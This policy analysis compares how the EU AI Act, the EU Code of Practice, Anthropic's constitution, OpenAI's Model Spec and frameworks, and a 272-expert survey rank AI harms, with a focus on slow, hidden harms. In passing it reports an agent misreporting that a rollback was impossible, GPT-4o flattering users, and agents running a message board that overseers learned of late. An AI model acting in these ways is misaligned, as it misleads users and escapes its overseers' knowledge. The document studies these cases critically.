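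No criterion covers detectability, and one works against hidden harms. The Commission must consider how far a use has already caused harm or serious concern, as shown, for example, by reports to national authorities. If nobody has traced a harm to the system, there will be no reports of it. (A documented allegation can also count, so a well-argued warning might be enough.)

The restriction to existing areas probably matters more. An agent that marks school essays is already high-risk, because the list includes systems that evaluate students. But bookkeeping isn't in any listed area, so the Commission couldn't use Article 7 to add an agent that keeps a firm's accounts, even if the profession were disappearing.

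### The EU Code of Practice

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must also assess what the AI Act calls systemic risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can do so. Signing it is voluntary. A developer that signs must always assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- loss of control over the model;
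- cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation.

It must also look for other systemic risks. The Code lists six characteristics that help make a risk systemic. The risk may grow with the model's capabilities or with its reach. It may develop too quickly for countermeasures to keep up, set off other risks, or be difficult or impossible to reverse. A few people or events may also be able to cause disproportionate damage.

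The Code covers more degrees of irreversibility than Article 7 does. It includes permanent changes (roughly grade 5 on the irreversibility scale) and changes that would take extraordinary effort or resources to repair (roughly grade 4). Reach is close to breadth, but it describes how widely people use the model rather than how many people a particular harm affects.

The Code treats speed as a reason for concern because a fast harm leaves people little time to respond. It has no matching characteristic for slow, hidden harms, which people have time to address but don't know about. It comes closest in its definition of harmful manipulation, which mentions influence that people are unaware of or can't reasonably detect. Developers must therefore consider this type of hidden harm, but the Code doesn't tell them to rank other slow harms higher for being hard to notice.

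#### Incident deadlines

The Code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office:

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

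A breach has a shorter deadline than a death, presumably because a quick warning can stop the breach from spreading, so the deadlines are not ordered by severity alone.

Every deadline starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. Suppose an agent leaves a drug allergy out of a summary on January 10 and the patient dies. The hospital records the death as a doctor's mistake. In November, a review traces the omission to the agent, and the model's developer learns of this on November 20. It then has until November 30 to report, so it can meet the deadline more than ten months after the death. If the same fault had killed one patient a month, ten more would have died before the developer knew.

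California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act similarly requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

Such deadlines shorten the time between one organisation noticing a problem and others hearing about it, but not the time before anybody notices. A company that looks harder for incidents will have more to report, so the deadlines alone give it a reason not to look. The Code partly corrects this by requiring developers to search for incidents, for example in media reports, research papers and incident databases, and to make it easy for users to report them. These sources mostly contain harms that somebody has already recognised.

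"Aware" can also be unclear in a large company. OpenAI's leaders, for example, learned of the agents' message board weeks after one of the company's teams had seen signs of it.

Companies can't report faults they don't know about, but a law can require them to check regularly. The aviation rule on latent failures does this when it makes inspections mandatory. An equivalent rule for AI might require developers to check a sample of completed tasks every month for named faults, which would limit how long those faults could stay hidden.

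### Criteria that the model applies

Article 7 and the Code are for people who assess a system. Two other documents also give criteria to the model, which has to apply them during a task.

#### Anthropic's constitution

In January 2026, Anthropic published a constitution describing the values and behaviour it wants from its Claude models. Under it, Claude should weigh a harm's likelihood, severity and reversibility, and how many people it would affect. Claude should also consider how much its help adds to what is freely available, whether it would be a direct or distant cause of the harm, and whether the people at risk have consented. The first of these three factors is similar to contingency in the framework for rating lock-in.

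The constitution accounts for breadth by having Claude treat its response to a message as a policy. Claude should imagine everyone who might plausibly send that message and choose the response that would be best across all of them. Some requests are so dangerous that it should refuse even if only one sender in a million would misuse the answer. Anthropic also notes that all copies of a model share the same weights, so their choices are highly correlated and consistent mistakes add up.

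When Claude works on its own, it should be especially careful about destructive actions, because stopping to ask a person is usually most worth the delay just before such an action. When a request could help somebody gain power, Claude should consider whether the result might become entrenched, which is the clearest use of lock-in as a criterion in any of these documents. A few harms, such as helping to make weapons of mass destruction, are subject to absolute limits that Claude isn't supposed to weigh against anything else, and these resemble a severity floor.

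Under the constitution, secrecy is a warning sign when somebody seeks power, and Claude should be suspicious of any influence on a person that it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing. Both rules concern deliberate concealment, so they don't cover harms that stay hidden without anyone concealing them, such as an overwritten formula. The constitution includes no instruction to estimate how long a harm would go unnoticed.

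Letting the model weigh harms covers actions that nobody graded in advance, but the model has information only about its own task. It may misjudge whether people can undo an action, as Replit's agent did when it reported that a rollback was impossible. Without outside information, it also can't detect that a harm too small to matter in one conversation is occurring in a million others, so designers still need a register for such harms.

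#### OpenAI's Model Spec

In the October 2025 version of its *Model Spec*, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI told models to take extra care with actions that are difficult or impossible to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. It also told them to default to inaction when two of the most basic rules conflict. Inaction is usually safe when an agent is deciding whether to delete something, but an agent that follows up missed test results can do irreversible harm by doing nothing.

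OpenAI announced a new version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new version reorganized the guidance around five values: models should be faithful to what people intend, minimize harm, be honest and open, support human agency, and act with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering an action's foreseeable consequences. Irreversibility and breadth are not among the five values, though both can matter when a model considers consequences.

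Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the principle of controlling and communicating side effects has moved from root level, the highest, to user level. This change directly affects irreversible actions. Nobody can override a root-level rule, but users and developers can explicitly override a user-level one.

In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi regrets the change but adds that, according to a Claude model he consulted, it makes no practical difference given what users could already do. That may be right when the side effects fall on the user, but it is less reassuring for third parties. If a user tells an agent to tidy a shared folder and not to worry about side effects, the agent may delete the files of colleagues who had no say in that instruction.

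Another rule in the new version, set at root level, does strengthen protection. It requires models to treat the side effects of their actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even if the task looks like a simulation or a test. This closes a gap, because an agent that mistakes a real database for a fake one has no reason to consider whether it can restore the data.

The new version names three sources of risk, which thezvi lists as manipulation by third parties, failures by the model, and harmful instructions from users or developers. If a student learns less because an agent drafted an essay as asked, that harm doesn't fit any of the three very well. The value of human agency covers this case because it means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A model that followed it might offer to comment on the student's own draft.

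CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version of its model guidelines, so it is unclear how often they will follow it.

### How OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion

OpenAI also has rules for choosing which dangers to track in its most capable models. Persuasion was one of four tracked categories in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023. When OpenAI assessed GPT-4o in August 2024, it rated persuasion medium and the other three low.

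In April 2025, the company dropped persuasion. Under the second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), it tracks a capability only if the risk meets all five of these criteria:

| Criterion | What it requires | How persuasion fares |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Someone can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm | Probably meets it, though the path is long |
| Measurable | Tests can closely track the potential for that harm | Tests can measure persuasiveness, but not easily what it does to a society |
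| Severe | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Doubtful, because the definition puts no value on a fair election |
| Net new | The outcome was not possible with the tools of 2021 at that scale or cost, or for that actor | Partly, since propaganda is old but cheap personal conversation with millions of people is not |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | People feel the harm at once, or nobody can feasibly remedy it | Usually fails, because opinions change slowly and can change back |

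The last column is a rough assessment, not OpenAI's. OpenAI cited its definition of severe harm and said persuasion risks did not fit its criteria, but it did not explain this criterion by criterion.

It also pointed out that its rules already banned using its products to manipulate political views, and said it planned to handle persuasion through the Model Spec, a ban on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It argued that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards and laws for showing where AI content came from.

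Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, soon told Fortune that the change was a mistake at a time when language models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch, who studies technology policy, said the change ignored context, because persuasion can be extremely dangerous to children, people who know little about AI and people in authoritarian states.

Radsch points to a real gap in the criteria, which count total deaths and dollars but not how vulnerable the victims are. Etzioni's objection is weaker against the framework as written, because a model can become much more persuasive without bringing anyone closer to a harm that kills thousands. OpenAI had a reasonable case for keeping a framework about mass casualties narrow, but it then needed equally demanding requirements for the harms it removed from the framework.

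#### What the criteria do to hidden harms

Because the fifth criterion uses the word "or", a slow harm can still qualify if nobody could remedy it. The criterion excludes slow harms that people could remedy if they noticed them, which describes many hidden harms. For example, users who are losing their judgment could get it back by working without the agent for a while, but they have no reason to try until they notice the loss.

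Developers can also leave out a severe risk because it is hard to measure. OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons from its tracked categories to a list for further research, partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside classified settings. The company said it would still prioritise research on nuclear risks because of their severity.

For one risk, though, OpenAI seems to have treated difficulty of detection as a reason to track it. It gave AI self-improvement its own tracked category because self-improvement could rapidly accelerate capabilities in a way that would be hard to track and perhaps impossible to remedy. That reasoning would also favour tracking other hidden harms if OpenAI applied it generally.

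OpenAI considers the time before detection when it judges safeguards for the risks it tracks, but not when it decides which risks to track. One argument for a safeguard is that monitors can catch malicious users within an acceptable time, before they do too much harm.

#### The return of manipulation in 2026

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, sets out how the company meets California's law and the EU Code. It covers harmful manipulation, one of the four risks that the Code makes mandatory, but OpenAI described its approach to this risk as exploratory and was still at an early stage with it. For the other three, OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm and defines three tiers of increasing capability, which it has not done for manipulation. Most of the tiers for loss of control are also exploratory.

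OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may deal with many manipulation risks better than testing a model beforehand. There is a good argument for this. A test of persuasiveness measures an ability that is both useful and dangerous, since a model that writes a convincing leaflet against smoking can also write convincing propaganda. An influence campaign also depends on who runs it, how many accounts they have and which audience they choose, and a test before release doesn't measure these factors.

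Monitoring starts only after people are exposed. If OpenAI closes the accounts behind an influence campaign in its sixth week, the readers keep whatever beliefs they formed in the first five, and an election may have taken place. Monitoring works best against organised misuse, which leaves patterns across accounts. It is worse at finding a model that slightly shifts the opinions of everyone who talks to it, because there is no unusual account to find.

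OpenAI expects to learn of safety incidents through automated monitoring, employees, user feedback, regulators, the press and reviews of activity, but people who have been successfully manipulated are unlikely to complain about it.

The two methods can work together, and the GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows why a developer might want both. OpenAI began releasing it nine days after publishing the framework that left out persuasion. The company noticed the model's flattery within days, but users already had the update. Tests of political persuasion might not have caught the problem, since flattery is a different fault, but a test for sycophancy before release probably would have.

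OpenAI says it will keep using and revising the Preparedness Framework alongside the newer one, but neither framework sets a level of persuasive ability at which the company would hold back a model. However, according to thezvi, the October 2026 Model Spec kept its red lines unchanged, including a promise not to allow the use of OpenAI's models for targeted or large-scale manipulation.

#### Size thresholds and single incidents

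The two frameworks also define severe harm differently. The newer one, following California's law, includes any risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. Its financial threshold is hundreds of times lower than the older framework's.

A lower threshold does little to capture harms spread thinly across many users. For losses to reach even $200 billion under the Preparedness Framework, each of 500 million users would have to lose $400. Under the newer framework, a loss of $2 each, or $1 billion in total, would be enough, but it would have to come from one incident. A loss of a few cents a week might therefore not count, however large the total became.

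None of the four entries in the worked ranking comes near the older threshold. Only the simultaneous payment failure, with a loss of $5 billion, exceeds the newer framework's $1 billion threshold. But it fits none of that framework's four categories, because it involves no weapon, attack or manipulation, and the company can still shut the agent down. The gradual loss of judgment, which had the highest expected loss of the four, is too small and too slow to meet the newer framework's criteria, and it doesn't fit any of the categories either.

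The frameworks can be sound and useful despite these omissions. OpenAI chose a high bar so that the gravest risks would get enough attention, and it says its other safety work deals with lesser harms. But an agent's designers would be mistaken to treat a framework for catastrophes as a complete list of harms.

### A panel of 272 experts

Developers and regulators choose their criteria first and then find the risks that meet them. Another approach is to give experts a list of risks and ask how bad each could be. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did this in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asking 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 types of risk.

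The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, read one another's anonymous answers and reasons, and can then change their own. This lets them learn from each other without deferring to whoever is most senior. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 experts completed all of them. Experts rated severity only for the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

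Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, according to how likely each was over the next five years. An expert who was unsure could spread the points widely. Some of the levels were:

- Substantial: 1 to 99 casualties, or losses of $1 million to $100 million.
- Severe: up to 1 million deaths, or losses of $100 million to $10 billion.
- Catastrophic: more than 1 million deaths, losses above $100 billion, or damage on the scale of a civilisation to something like democracy or privacy.

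The experts did this twice, once assuming that governments and companies add no new measures against AI risks, and once assuming that they take practical, cost-effective ones. These five risks had the highest average severity without new measures:

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
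| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False or misleading information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 5% to 10% |

The averages are so close that their order means little. Ranking the risks by the chance of catastrophe instead would move competition from a tie for first place to fourth.

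The experts put the chance of catastrophe without new measures at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. With practical measures, the chance stayed above 10% for environmental harm, the combined risk of inequality and unemployment, dangerous capabilities, weapons and concentration of power, and no risk fell below 5%.

#### How far to trust the percentages

Saeri and colleagues warn against combining the results for the 18 risks as if the risks were independent. If each had exactly a 10% chance, this would give an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030, but the risks are probably correlated, and nobody asked the experts about the combined chance. Some risks also overlap, so an attack with a biological weapon that an AI helped to design could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities.

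The experts may also be too pessimistic. People who volunteer for a survey on AI risk are probably more worried than their colleagues, and specialists in a risk tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Forecasting tournaments have put the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%, but they set the threshold for a catastrophe at 800 million deaths, so their figures aren't directly comparable with the survey's. Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as a summary of what experts believe. For a register, the differences between risks are more useful than the absolute figures.

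#### Doubts about equating different harms

A single scale for deaths, financial losses and damage to democracy has to treat certain amounts of each as equal. The scale's top level starts at either 1 million deaths or $100 billion, which implies a value of $100,000 per death. The British safety regulator uses £1.65 million, more than ten times as much, so a risk can count as catastrophic much more easily because of financial losses than because of deaths.

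Saeri and colleagues raise this problem themselves, asking how many deaths would be equivalent to systematic voter suppression. They suggest that a lasting authoritarian regime might rank with 100 million deaths rather than 1 million. Experts could also have focused on whichever kind of damage was easiest to count, and two who gave the same rating may have been thinking of quite different events.

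During testing, they raised the threshold for catastrophic losses from $10 billion to $100 billion because some AI risks already cause more than $10 billion in damage each year. As a result, a $50 billion loss has no level of its own.

Unlike the single-incident rule, the scale allows small losses to add up. If a billion people each lost $20 a year for five years, the total would be $100 billion. But experts would have to think to add up the losses, and Saeri and colleagues suspect that people can picture a security disaster more easily than a gradual social change. If so, the ratings for slow harms are too low.

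One of their results fits this suspicion. They also asked every expert to name the three risks that worried them most, and overreliance on AI and unsafe use came eighth on that list but only 20th by severity. Experts may have been thinking of harms that the scale doesn't capture, or they may worry more about familiar risks outside their own field. Disinformation and influence, which is close to the category OpenAI dropped, came third on the list, named by 22% of experts.

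#### The five-year horizon

Saeri and colleagues chose a five-year period because it is short enough for experts to judge from current trends and long enough for AI to change a lot. This period suits cyberattacks, which do their damage quickly, but it leaves out most of the damage from slow harms. If a harm's yearly damage grows linearly from zero, the first five years include a quarter of the damage done in ten years and a sixteenth of that done in twenty.

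The five-year horizon also leaves out lock-in. If one file format becomes impossible to leave in 2029 and customers abandon another in 2031, both could do the same damage by September 2030, even though only the first would still have its users locked in after 2031. Similarly, a firm whose clients will have no competent bookkeepers in six years would have almost nothing to report within the five years.

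A longer horizon would make the estimates less reliable, since few people can say much about AI in 2045. A team using the panel's method could keep the five-year horizon and also ask experts how hard it would be to get out of the situation that exists in 2030. The experts could answer by judging conditions in that year, without forecasting the decades after it.
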